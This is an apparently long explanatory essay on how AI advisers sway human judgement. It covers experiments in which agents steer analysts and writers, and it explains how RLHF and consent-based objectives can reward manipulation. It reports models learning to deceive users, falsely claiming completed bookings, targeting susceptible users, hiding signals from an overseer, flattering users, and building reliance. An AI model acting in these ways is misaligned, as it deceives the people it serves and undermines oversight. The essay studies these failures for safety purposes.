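A campaign could choose at random which neighbourhoods receive texts from its chatbot, then compare the counted votes there with those in the other neighbourhoods. If several campaigns did this and found almost no difference, the sceptics would have much better evidence than the midterm results. But if AI began winning large sales contracts that the best human salespeople had failed to get, it would be hard to maintain that its advantage exists only in experiments.

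To test the effects of long relationships, researchers could recruit people who agree to spend a year using an adviser that may be slanted, then question them again several months after they stop. Velez and colleagues had planned a second survey four weeks after their main one, but cancelled it because the effect of hidden persuasion was so small, so they also don't know how long the effect of the open conversation lasted.

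To find out whether an AI can settle a choice, researchers could recruit people on both sides of a decision with real money at stake and randomly assign which result the AI adviser seeks. If people's original views still predicted what they chose, the adviser would have influenced the choice without settling it. If 95% of people on each side chose the result the adviser sought, the adviser would have almost settled it. Giving half of the participants an independent adviser as well would show whether a second source of information restores people's influence over the result.

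## How people use AI recommendations when the decision is theirs

Anthropic has run an experiment much like this, reported in *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), using random draws to decide which result the adviser would favour. The paper starts from the common assumption that the agent writes the code and offers advice while the expert makes the decisions that matter. The press accurately reported that 86% of the experts' choices followed Claude's advice and that few experts acknowledged its part, but it is easy to read too much into the second finding.

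### Fifty analysts and a coin toss

In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin gave 50 professional analysts an AI agent, Claude Code, that could do the programming and statistics, along with data from an invented farming cooperative. The analysts had to estimate how much an advisory service had raised productivity, then recommend whether to extend it to every farm or end it. The cooperative's board wanted a gain of about 3% to 4%.

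Along the way, the analysts faced four choices in which both options were defensible. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists them:

- measure the crop per hectare, or per dollar of operating costs
- compare how farms changed after joining the service, or compare farms directly and adjust for their differences
- assess only the farms that joined, or the whole membership
- count every farm equally, or give more weight to farms that produce more.

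Each choice could move the estimate by several percentage points, according to the Chinese outlet 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”* (2026). Together, the choices could therefore push the result above or below the board's threshold.

*Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), from the German site KIberblick, describes a study in which researchers secretly tossed a coin for each analyst and each choice to decide which option the AI agent would favour. They did the same for the final recommendation. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly, leave the data alone, and change its view if the data clearly supported the other option.

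The analysts chose the favoured option 86% of the time on the four choices. Normally a high rate of agreement proves little, because the advice may simply be good. Here a coin had picked the advice, so without any influence the rate would have been about 50%. If no analyst chose an option just to spite the agent, the coin settled about 72% of the choices. The analysts made the other 28% for their own reasons, and half of those matched the coin by luck:

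0.72 + 0.28 ÷ 2 = 0.86

This is the second half of the two-way test, in which the outcome changes when the adviser's preference changes. When an analyst had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, the analyst switched 60% of the time, so the analysts' own views still had some influence. But the agent stated its preference first in 77% of the decisions, and in 39% the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

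The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation, where its view shifted the result by about 17 percentage points, which could be chance. However, the coin tosses for the four earlier choices alone predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or end the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common answer. Herdağdelen and colleagues hadn't planned this analysis, so it needs repeating. If it holds up, an adviser could get a council to sell a playing field without trying to influence the final vote, by choosing how to count the people who use the field.

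### Whether the analysts knew what had moved them

Afterwards, the researchers asked the analysts to justify their choices. 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

Wright (2026), in *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds*, concludes that the analysts passed off Claude's reasoning as their own "apparently completely unconsciously". The 15% figure can't show that they did this unconsciously. An analyst asked why she counted every farm equally will usually give the reason without saying where she heard it, and she might do the same with an argument from a textbook. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or just went along, and report that the analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately.

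The finding is still a problem for auditors, who would find competent reasoning in these justifications and, in most cases, no sign of the agent. The analysts couldn't have reported the coin toss either, because none of them suspected it. Wright does note that six guessed the study was about AI's influence on people.

In an older experiment, researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with altered asking prices, and the agents' valuations followed those prices as closely as the students' did. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, but the agents largely denied it and credited their professional judgement, according to The Transmitter.

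### Whether it was reasonable to follow the agent

Eleven analysts in the study chose to work without AI. Serious flaws in method or code appeared in 55% of their analyses, compared with 6% of those done with AI, and they typically took 90 minutes rather than 65, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026). The comparison is weak because 55% of this group is only about six analyses, and people who turn down AI may differ from those who accept it. Still, an analyst who let Claude write the code was probably being sensible.

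An analyst who has watched the agent fix ten bugs may also trust it to decide whether a large farm should count for more than a small one, without noticing that this is a different kind of question. Being good at code doesn't qualify the agent to answer it, because the answer depends on what the cooperative is for. Nobody asked the board, which might have had a firm opinion.

The experiment probably exaggerates what happens in ordinary work, because the researchers had told the agent to take sides. The analysts knew the statistical methods but were new to farming, and almost a third had two years' experience or less in analysis. They did only one task, using synthetic data. The researchers also registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. These limitations are unlikely to account for the whole effect of 72 percentage points, but the effect could be much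 smaller among people who know their subject well.

Ordinary agents also favour some options over others. KIberblick reports that the agent, without instructions to favour anything, picked the same five options in 91% of runs. If 20 towns asked it to evaluate similar services, most might get the same method and mistake the matching results for independent confirmation.

Expertise may help more when some answers are plainly wrong. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026) describes 20 professionals who thought aloud while doing a data-science hiring test with an AI agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. The experts finished less of the test, but they more often broke it into parts and checked the agent's work. In Anthropic's study, neither experience nor self-rated expertise reliably reduced the agent's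 influence, although a sample of 50 could easily miss a moderate difference. Neither option in that study was an error, so checking for errors wouldn't have helped the analysts much.

### Writing with a slanted assistant

An assistant can also influence people who asked only for help with their wording. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users’ Views* with a writing assistant biased for or against social media. Waldron (2023) reports in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* that people who used it were twice as likely as people writing alone to produce a paragraph that agreed with the assistant.

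Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, including Jakesch, have since run two more experiments with 2,582 people in all (described in Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*). In one, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised tests in schools. Some saw suggestions of about 24 words that favoured the tests, and could accept them by pressing a key. Those who saw the suggestions ended up nearly half a point more favourable to the tests, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote alone. That is about an eighth of the scale's range, roughly comparable to the 13-point shifts from open argument with an AI.

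Reading a list of the assistant's arguments before writing had a smaller effect, so the information alone doesn't explain the shift. Opinions also shifted among the roughly 30% of people who never accepted a suggestion. The suggestions may have changed what these people thought about while writing, but the experiments weren't designed to find the cause.

The other experiment recorded 1,097 people's opinions, then weeks later had them write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. People who wrote with the assistant moved towards the position its suggestions favoured, while the opinions of those who wrote without it did not change. Most people who saw slanted suggestions called the assistant reasonable and balanced, and most completely disagreed that it had influenced them.

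The researchers warned some people about the bias before they wrote and others straight afterwards, but their opinions shifted as much as everyone else's. "Nothing helped," said Mor Naaman, the Cornell professor who worked on the study, in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. Yet when Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed people a chatbot's instructions, its effect fell by about half. A general warning leaves writers to work out which suggestions are slanted, and each one may look fair to them. Williams-Ceci suspects that a warning would have to appear beside the suggestion itself to work. The experiments measured only short-term effects, so nobody knows whether the shifts last.

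*Reactive Writers* (2026) helps explain why people feel in charge. Its participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but they could judge only those the assistant suggested. A councillor who drafts a speech this way could sincerely defend every line and still omit the point she would have made without help.

### Records of people signing off

The best-known records of nominal sign-off outside experiments come from before 2025. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, a US health insurer, had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software had picked out the claims for rejection. Cigna said the software was a simple sorting tool that didn't use AI. Since January 2025, California has required a licensed clinician to make the decision when an insurer refuses care as medically unnecessary. This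 rules out refusals by software alone, but at Cigna doctors were already signing off on the rejections.

From 2014, software in Polish job centres sorted unemployed people into three groups that determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reported in 2015 that they did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against part of the scheme in 2018, and the government ended it the following year.

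The doctors' record is more damning than the Polish clerks'. Nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so the doctors can't have checked the files individually, even if many of the rejections were correct. The clerks, however, might have considered each case and agreed with the software.

Records from current AI systems are less dramatic. When Claude produced something that looked finished, such as a document or an app, users were 3.7 percentage points less likely to verify facts and 3.1 points less likely to question its reasoning, according to The Decoder. They may have checked the work elsewhere, or not needed it to be accurate. An Anthropic analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions is more reassuring, since people made most of the planning decisions and Claude mainly decided how to carry them out. But some plans attributed to people in the session logs may be ones the agent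 talked them into, the same problem found in the analysts' written justifications.

### Why a low override rate is ambiguous

Suppose a benefits office receives 1,000 AI recommendations and 20 are wrong. A careful clerk finds those 20 and overrides them, for an override rate of 2%. A bored clerk who overrides 20 at random to look busy has the same rate, but on average catches only 0.4 of the wrong ones.

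Trends are just as hard to interpret. If the rate falls from 2% to 0.5% over a year, the software may have improved or the clerks may have stopped reading. Both could be true, because people have less reason to check advice that is usually right. A high rate isn't proof of good oversight either, since a clerk can override good advice. In one older experiment on automation bias, 50 professionals read mammograms with and without computer assistance. The Transmitter reports that the six most skilled readers were worse at detecting difficult cancers with the assistance.

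### Telling agreement from passivity

The most direct test is to plant known errors. The office's manager could slip some false recommendations among the real ones, count how many each clerk catches, and withdraw any they miss before anyone is affected. Even five planted errors are informative, because a clerk who normally catches half of all errors would miss all five only about once in 32 tries. The planted errors have to resemble the ones that matter, because a councillor who spots a wrong total in every briefing may still miss a buried petition.

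Sabour and colleagues used a version of this in their experiment on hidden aims, published in *PNAS* in September 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), participants gave ratings before and after talking to an adviser. The researchers had designed one option in each decision to be best, so following the adviser to a worse option couldn't be mistaken for good judgement.

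Collecting a judgement before showing the advice also lets an auditor measure how far it moves someone. If a councillor first puts the cost of draining the field at £20,000, the adviser says £40,000 and she settles on £35,000, the advice has moved her three-quarters of the way:

(35,000 − 20,000) ÷ (40,000 − 20,000) = 0.75

That might be wise if the adviser has seen the invoices. To find out whether she is weighing the advice or just accepting it, the auditor needs to vary its quality and check whether poor advice changes her decision less. For choices with no right answer, the auditor can vary which side the adviser takes, as Anthropic did.

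Writing down a view before seeing an agent's recommendation may help people resist its influence, as well as helping researchers measure that influence. Analysts who had taken a side held out against the agent 40% of the time, whereas only 14% of all choices went against its preference. The researchers didn't assign anyone to take a side, so those analysts may have been more confident from the start. The researchers suggest that agents could ask for the user's view first or give the best argument for each option, but they didn't test either idea. The council could easily try the first by having members record a provisional vote before they open the briefing. This would work better for the playing field, which they have all walked across, than for a drainage contract they know nothing about.

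## Why training AI for approval or consent can reward manipulation

The agent in Anthropic's experiment took sides because researchers had told it to. An AI system could also learn to steer people without such instructions if its developers train it to win people's approval.

Developers commonly train AI systems with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People rate or compare a system's answers, a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their ratings, and the developers adjust the system so that its answers get higher predicted ratings. This is an *approval-based objective*, a training goal that rewards a system when people rate highly or accept what it does. One advantage is that people can often recognise good advice that they couldn't have described beforehand. But how well this works depends heavily on when they give the rating.

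### The same people, asked twice

Suppose the town's adviser can follow one of two plans. Under the honest plan, it reports the facts about the playing field and does what the members want. Under the manipulative plan, it spends a year changing what they want and then arranges a sale. Someone describes both plans to the members in full at the start, asks for a rating out of 10, and asks again when the year is over. These ratings are invented:

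| Plan | Rating in advance | Rating afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 7 | 7 |
| Manipulative | 3 | 9 |

*Foresight approval* is people's judgement of an action before it has affected them, and *hindsight approval* is their judgement afterwards. Training on foresight approval favours the honest plan by four points, while training on hindsight approval favours the manipulative plan by two. Even a system that doesn't understand what manipulation is will follow the manipulative plan more and more often if it tries both plans by chance and the developers reinforce whichever gets more hindsight approval.

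Asking more people wouldn't help. The 9 is sincere, and a thousand residents whose tastes the adviser had changed would give the same answer.

Yet people often have good reason to trust their later judgement. If the members rated a drainage scheme 8 in advance and it then flooded 40 houses, they would lower their rating to 2, and the second rating would be the better guide. A later rating reflects both what people have learned and how the system has influenced them, and nobody can tell from the number how much is due to each.

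### Mistakes that later ratings correct

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) give the best evidence for collecting ratings later. They trained small open models as shopping assistants that could see product details hidden from the customers. Another language model played the customers and rated the service. When it rated each conversation immediately, satisfaction rose during training while the customers' real benefit fell below zero, because they were buying things that lacked the feature they had asked for. In one example, the assistant told a customer who wanted an 8K television that two of the options had 8K screens, when none did.

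The researchers then simulated what happened after the purchase and showed this to the rater before it gave a score. With this change, satisfaction and real benefit rose together. The assistants trained this way also did better in a study with human participants.

The immediate ratings in this experiment differ from foresight approval in the sense used here, so the findings don't contradict the two-plan example. Liang and colleagues call the ratings foresight because the customer hasn't yet seen the product. But the customer gives an immediate rating after the assistant has already persuaded them, and before they can learn how the purchase turned out.

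The method works because events expose the false belief. Someone who wanted an 8K screen still wants one when the box arrives, so they have reason to lower their rating if the screen isn't 8K. But if the council members have come to want a car park and get one, nothing happens that would make them lower their rating.

### The paperclip advertisement

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report on getting AI systems to reveal what they know, describes an extreme case in which a brilliant marketer who wants as many paperclips as possible picks a ten-second advertisement to show a man. Five years after watching it, the man decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes his time to making them. An AI that judges outcomes by his opinion at that point would rate showing him the advertisement as an excellent decision.

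The answer is different under foresight approval, because the man can look at a prediction of his life in five years before he watches anything and say that he doesn't want to become that person. He can know a great deal about the consequences, as long as he gives his verdict before they have changed him.

If a person can study the whole process and find nothing wrong with it, the report relies on the earlier idea of consulting the many people he might become. Nobody has to work out how the advertisement works, because this kind of manipulation is rare unless someone has searched for it.

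Rarity can also be a misleading sign of manipulation. Christiano and colleagues imagine that most mixtures of air would slowly drive people mad without any obvious symptoms. Most of a person's possible selves would then be mad, and the sane one, breathing ordinary air, would look manipulated because it is rare. The researchers would therefore have the AI also favour conditions like those people are adapted to.

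### How hindsight comes back

It's easy to see what has gone wrong with a man obsessed by paperclips. But suppose today's judges are comparing predictions of life in 2060, full of unfamiliar technologies and customs. They can't tell whether a new custom is progress or the result of manipulation, so they pick the future whose people seem most content.

If judges rate possible futures by how much the people living in them approve, the highest-rated future may be the one in which the AI made people easiest to please. The judges decide in advance, but they base their verdict on the approval of people whom the AI would already have changed. The same thing happens if the judges see only written reports from people in each future, who may sincerely describe a disaster as a triumph.

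Christiano and colleagues propose two protections. The first would keep the judges separate from the people they judge, so that a future doesn't score better because its inhabitants have been made easy to please. The second would look ahead in small steps. A woman today can't evaluate the world of 2060, but she can judge whether she would trust the person she'll be tomorrow, partly from ordinary signs such as whether that person is safe and has eaten. That person then chooses whom to trust the day after, and so on.

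Small errors could add up along this chain. Christiano and colleagues accept the risk because people already decide day by day what sort of person to become. The comparison is fair if people have time to decide slowly. The proposal assumes they do, because their AI systems will keep them safe and hold on to resources for them in the meantime.

### Consent has the same weakness

A *consent-based objective* lets an AI act only when the affected people agree. The council votes before the land changes hands, so its vote is foresight approval of the sale. But by the time it votes in December, the adviser has been briefing the members since January, so they are judging those briefings in hindsight.

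Suppose the adviser scores 4 points if the council leases the field and 10 if it sells, and either requires the council's approval. The probability that the members would approve is 0.9 for a lease and 0.1 for a sale. The expected scores are 3.6 and 1, so the adviser proposes the lease. If a year of slanted briefings would raise the probability of approving a sale to 0.8, the expected score for a sale would rise to 8. The adviser never breaks the consent rule, but the rule gives it a reason to manipulate the members, either by changing what they want or by making them depend on the adviser.

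*Optimisation in manipulating humans* describes the same problem for an AI that pursues whatever goal people agree to. Such an AI would do best if people agreed to the goal that is easiest to achieve. The essay suggests detecting this by changing the AI's preferences slightly and seeing whether people end up with different values. It also notes that the test would miss an AI that turned people into yes-men who agree to anything it suggests. Yes-men are useful for many different aims, so people would turn out the same whatever the AI's preferences were.

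The two-way test works better here because it is based on outcomes. A council that always agrees with its adviser will build a car park if the adviser prefers car parks and a park if the adviser prefers parks.

### Eight objectives and their faults

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, looked for an objective that avoids these problems. Standard reinforcement learning models describe a situation, the actions available, how each action changes the situation, and a fixed rule for scoring the results. The paper's model adds the person's "cognitive state", which covers beliefs, wants, emotions and anything else that affects how the person scores events. The AI's actions can change this state, so the person may score the same event well at one time and badly at another.

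In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob as he is would score the first exposure at −100. It would also turn him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each later one at 100. If the AI adds up Bob's score at each moment, three exposures come to:

−100 + 100 + 100 = 100

An AI that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore convert Bob. If only his final opinion counts, planning one step ahead is enough, because Bob will approve of the conversion once he has been converted.

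Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result about adding up scores moment by moment. It applies to simple cases in which an AI can push a person from one outlook to another and the person can't go back. If the changed person would give higher scores in the long run than the AI could get from the original one, then an AI that plans far enough ahead always does best by changing the person. The AI loses points once, when it changes the person, but the gain continues afterwards. If converting the council loses the adviser 500 points and then brings in 10 more every month, the adviser makes up the loss after 50 months.

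They then compare eight objectives:

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final | The person at the end | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial | The person at the start | Locks in old views, and can still change the person |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have developed without the AI | Gives up on helping people improve on that, and can still change them |
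| Constrained real-time | The person at each moment, if the AI leaves their development unaltered | Often permits little except inaction |
| Myopic | The person now, one step at a time | Some influence pays off immediately, and the system is less capable |
| Privileged | One "correct" version of the person | Somebody has to choose that version |
| Unambiguously desirable | Every version of the person the AI could bring about | One version's objection can block everything |

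The paper compares standard RLHF to the "final" objective, because people judge an answer after reading it. The last objective in the table, which is the most careful, allows an AI to influence someone only if no possible version of that person would be worse off, by their own judgment, than if the AI had done nothing. In Bob's case, the AI can meet this condition only by doing nothing.

The theorem covers only the effect of planning further ahead. For the eight objectives, Carroll and colleagues rely on small invented examples, which show that each objective can go wrong. The examples don't show how often that would happen or rule out a better ninth objective, and Carroll and colleagues say only that a straightforward solution may not exist. They also point out that the same numbers can describe good influence, which would apply to any ninth objective too. Suppose the AI teaches Bob to enjoy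 a kind of music that he expected to hate. His scores could be exactly the same, and most people would be glad for him. Somebody therefore has to judge which kind of change is acceptable, because the mathematics doesn't distinguish the two cases.

### Models that single out susceptible users

Experiments show that training can produce this behaviour as well as permit it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) took an open model that had already had safety training and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Within a few rounds, the model learned to encourage drug use and violence when users wanted encouragement, and to report that it had booked a ticket when the booking had failed.

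Most people wouldn't reward a chatbot for encouraging them to take drugs, so in another version only 2% of the users did. The model learned to recognise these users from their background details and behaved badly only with them, so it lost no reward from the other 98%. This also makes the behaviour hard to find, because an auditor who read 20 random conversations would have about a 67% chance of seeing no susceptible user. Standard tests for sycophancy (excessive agreement) and toxic language did not distinguish this model from the original.

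The obvious fixes worked only partly. Adding safety examples, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data, improved the model's test scores but had little effect on its harmful behaviour. The researchers then tried having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The booking assistant stopped lying about tickets but learned to talk people out of travelling, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather.

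No real people took part in these conversations, and other language models supplied all the ratings. The experiment also didn't show anything like a year-long manipulation campaign. Williams and colleagues tried training over as many as ten steps, but the training became unstable and produced little more harm than training over one or two.

### A disputed experiment with human raters

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used real people as raters, giving them three minutes to check an answer about a long passage or ten minutes to check a computer program. After RLHF, the raters approved between 6 and 14 percentage points more of the model's work, although the work was hardly more accurate. They also accepted wrong answers more often, by 24 points for the passages and 18 for the programs.

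These figures are no longer safe to rely on. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found major bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. When they fixed the problems in one experiment, they found no support for the original claim. According to a reader's comment on *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen maintains that the set-up was realistic. Chandna and colleagues argue that this study doesn't show models learning to mislead people. They don't dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to do so, and Carroll also worked on the experiments with susceptible users.

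### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

A clearer case is OpenAI's 25 April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and also encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's explanation that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which normally held sycophancy in check. Some testers found the model slightly "off" before its release. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that OpenAI launched it anyway because users in trials had rated it well. The company therefore used approval both to train the model and to decide whether the training had worked.

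OpenAI changed several things at once, so the episode doesn't show how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback alone contributed. But it is consistent with the higher ratings that users gave to potentially disempowering conversations with Claude.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's flattery on too much attention to short-term feedback and said it would weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That should discourage flattery that people later regret, but it could also reward influence that they never regret, such as the advertisement that makes someone love paperclips.

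### Whether training still rewards agreement

More recent work suggests that the incentive remains. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five open reward models on questions with known answers, adding a line in which the user suggested a wrong answer. In cases where a reward model otherwise scored the right answer higher, the added line made it score the user's suggestion higher 12% to 87% of the time, depending on the model and the questions. A chatbot trained with such a reward model would get higher scores by agreeing with a mistaken user. The reward models tested were fairly small, so the figures may not apply to the ones that leading companies use.

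Approval training may not be the only cause of sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes conflicting evidence on whether models are already sycophantic before people rate their answers. It also reports that, in a large set of human ratings, agreeing with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that sycophancy increases during RLHF and reports that larger models are more sycophantic because they are better at working out what a user believes. If so, making models more capable won't fix the problem by itself.

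Direct corrections have mixed results. *One Bias After Another* tested removing the part of each reward model's internal activity that tracks agreement with the user. This cut one model's rate of giving in from 36.5% to 16% on one set of questions, but raised another model's rate from 75.6% to 88.7% on a set of maths questions. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that users are sometimes right, so a model that ignores them may also ignore good evidence that it has made a mistake.

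### The price of foresight approval

Training on foresight approval removes the reward for changing the judge later, but not the reward for misleading the judge now. In the two-plan example, the members gave the manipulative plan a 3 because somebody described it to them in full. If the adviser writes the description, they might give it an 8. Foresight approval therefore depends on honest predictions. *Eliciting latent knowledge* mainly sought a way to get them, and described that problem as unsolved.

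People would also reject some changes they would be right to welcome. A councillor with no interest in wildlife might give a low rating to a plan that would teach her to love the meadow beside the playing field. That loss may be acceptable for a powerful system whose mistakes nobody could undo, but it would be strange for a teacher to follow the same rule.

### Planning one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned foresight approval into a training method. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system gets credit for an action from everything that follows:

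reward now + reward next month + reward the month after + …

Under MONA, it gets credit only for this:

reward now + the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later

Suppose the adviser writes a slanted briefing every month for a year. Each briefing immediately loses it one point, but together they win a December vote for a sale worth 30 points. Ordinary training adds these up to 18 points and reinforces all twelve briefings. Under MONA, the January briefing gets no credit for the December vote. It scores −1 plus whatever the overseer adds, and she has no reason to reward the slant unless she can see why it would be a good idea.

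Google DeepMind's researchers tried both methods on a model that assessed invented loan applications. The model had to rewrite each application without the applicant's nationality, then decide using only the rewritten version. The researchers had rigged the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while finances did so only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hint at the nationality through the tone of its rewrite. It described the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, then used that hint to decide. With MONA, it did about as well as is possible without the nationality.

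The method has four important limits:

- It doesn't prevent manipulation that pays off in a single step, so each briefing could still flatter the members.
- It leaves the system with a reason to make the overseer think well of its actions.
- The overseer must not base her approval on results. When the researchers let a fixed copy of the model finish the loan task and used the outcome as approval, the hidden signals came back.
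- It gives up good strategies that the overseer can't understand. Farquhar and colleagues' example is a move by AlphaGo, the Go program, that looked like a blunder to top players and turned out to be brilliant.

Because of the last drawback, they don't recommend MONA for today's systems. Planning only one step ahead can also make influence worse if nobody supplies good long-term approval. Carroll and colleagues describe a recommendation system that chooses clickbait because it counts only the next click. A system that planned further ahead would also count the user's loss of trust.

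MONA keeps results away from the overseer, whereas the shopping experiment shows them to the rater. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this conflict and argue that foresight, combined with other methods against single-step tricks, will be safer for systems far more capable than people. Ratings made after seeing the results seem better for an assistant that sells televisions, because its customers know what they want and soon find out whether they got it. The council's adviser has a year to influence what the members want, so the argument for foresight is much stronger there.

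### Ignoring gains from a changed mind

Developers could instead give a system no credit for gains it makes by changing the person. The simplest version scores everything by the person's original wishes. An adviser that made the members enthusiastic about car parks would then get no credit for their enthusiasm.

This can trap people in their old views. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot and at first endorses his own unhealthy habits of thought. A chatbot that serves Charlie's original preferences would keep encouraging those habits, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. The method also doesn't always stop a system from changing people. In another of their examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet. His AI assistant helps him become one, which makes him hate being a poet. The assistant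 keeps him working as a poet anyway, because his earlier self would have wanted that.

Scoring an AI by how people would have developed without it avoids some of this, since Charlie might have changed his mind unaided. But the chatbot then gets no credit for helping him do better than he would have alone, which is the purpose of a therapy chatbot.

Honest learning is a problem here, as it was for the two-way test. If the members rated a sale highly in January and an honest survey in June turned them against it, an adviser still using the January ratings would keep pushing for a sale. Carroll and colleagues' model can't separate what the members have learned from what they value, because it combines beliefs and wants in a single state.

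The members could update their ratings every January. The new ratings would reflect both what they had learned during the year and how the adviser had changed their tastes. An adviser gains from changing their minds if it plans beyond the next update, but not otherwise.

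## How dependence on AI advice can transfer control

Training an AI adviser for approval can also reward it for making people rely on it more, even if their preferences never change. But relying on an adviser isn't a mistake in itself. Philosophers call it *epistemic dependence* when someone relies on another person's knowledge for beliefs she can't check herself, and most of what anybody knows depends on this.

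### Why deferring to experts is often rational

*Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) gives the classic argument that a person can have good reason to believe something because she has good reason to think that someone else has good reason to believe it. Hardwig believed that relativity is correct, and thought this belief was rational, even though he had never seen the evidence and doubted that he could follow the mathematics. Similarly, a councillor can rationally believe an engineer about a drain without understanding hydrology, as long as she has good reason to think that the engineer did the work.

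Hardwig also argued that thinking for oneself is sometimes irrational. A councillor who insisted on judging every technical report herself would end up with cruder beliefs than one who trusted the engineer. She may raise objections, but she should usually let the engineer decide whether they are any good. Scientists depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig cites a physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in it.

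Other philosophers have adjusted the argument without rejecting deference. Almassi, in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, denies Hardwig's claim that a layperson who defers has no evidence for the belief itself, but agrees that experts depend on one another. Dellsén, in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, argues that people who serve as experts should still weigh the evidence for themselves. Even when experts rely on one another, someone has to have examined the evidence directly.

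Two limits on Hardwig's argument matter for control. It covers only questions that evidence can settle, so it supports deferring about the cost of drainage but not about how much a playing field is worth to the town. Hardwig also lets a layperson refuse to defer if the expert has a stake in the answer, is lying, or is hiding a mistake. He notes that these suspicions matter more to laypeople than to fellow experts, who can test the arguments directly. Such suspicions would be wrong about the council's loyal adviser and right about the hidden ruler, but the councillors are badly placed to tell which one they have.

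### How an adviser can gain from building reliance

Hardwig wrote about whether to trust an expert at a given moment. In *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, Adam Oberman, a mathematician at McGill University, examines what happens over a long relationship. In his example, a driver asks an assistant for directions, finds that it is usually right and stops checking. A year later, she can't work out the route alone.

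In his model, reliance is a number, ε, between 0 and 1. It is the share of the person's behaviour that follows the advice. The rest of the time, she does what she would have done anyway. After each exchange, reliance changes like this:

ε′ = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

Here δ is the share of existing reliance that fades, and η is how strongly the latest message builds reliance. The factor 1 − ε is how much further reliance can grow. With ε = 0.20, δ = 0 and η = 0.01, the next value of ε is 0.208.

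In each round, the adviser chooses between two kinds of message. The most helpful answer available builds no reliance. An engaging or flattering answer is slightly less useful, so it receives c less approval, but it raises ε. Oberman assumes that people who already rely on an adviser question it less and rate the same answer higher, which adds αε to the adviser's approval in every round. The adviser can therefore give up a little approval now to get more later.

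Suppose α is 1, c is 0.1, η is 0.01 and reliance never fades. The adviser also counts each round's approval as worth 95% of the round before, so γ, its patience, is 0.95. The first flattering message costs 0.1 and raises reliance by 0.01, which is worth this much in later approval:

0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ + …) = 0.19

The adviser gains almost twice as much from the message as it gives up by sending it. Later messages bring smaller gains because ε has less room to grow, and the gain from another message falls to 0.1 after 64 rounds, when ε reaches about 0.47. The adviser then gives only its most helpful answers, but nearly half of the person's behaviour now follows its advice.

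An impatient adviser wouldn't flatter. If γ is below about 0.909, the later approval from even the first flattering message is worth less than the 0.1 needed to justify it. Short sessions have the same effect. If the relationship starts afresh after 15 rounds, the first flattering message recovers only 0.097, which is too little, but with 16 rounds it recovers 0.102, which is enough.

The change from 15 rounds to 16 is small. In a 16-round session, only the first flattering message is worth sending, and it brings reliance to 1%. In a 30-round session, 12 are worth sending, and they bring reliance to about 11%. It matters more that one training reward can produce two kinds of adviser, because developers who tested this one only in short sessions would see only helpful answers.

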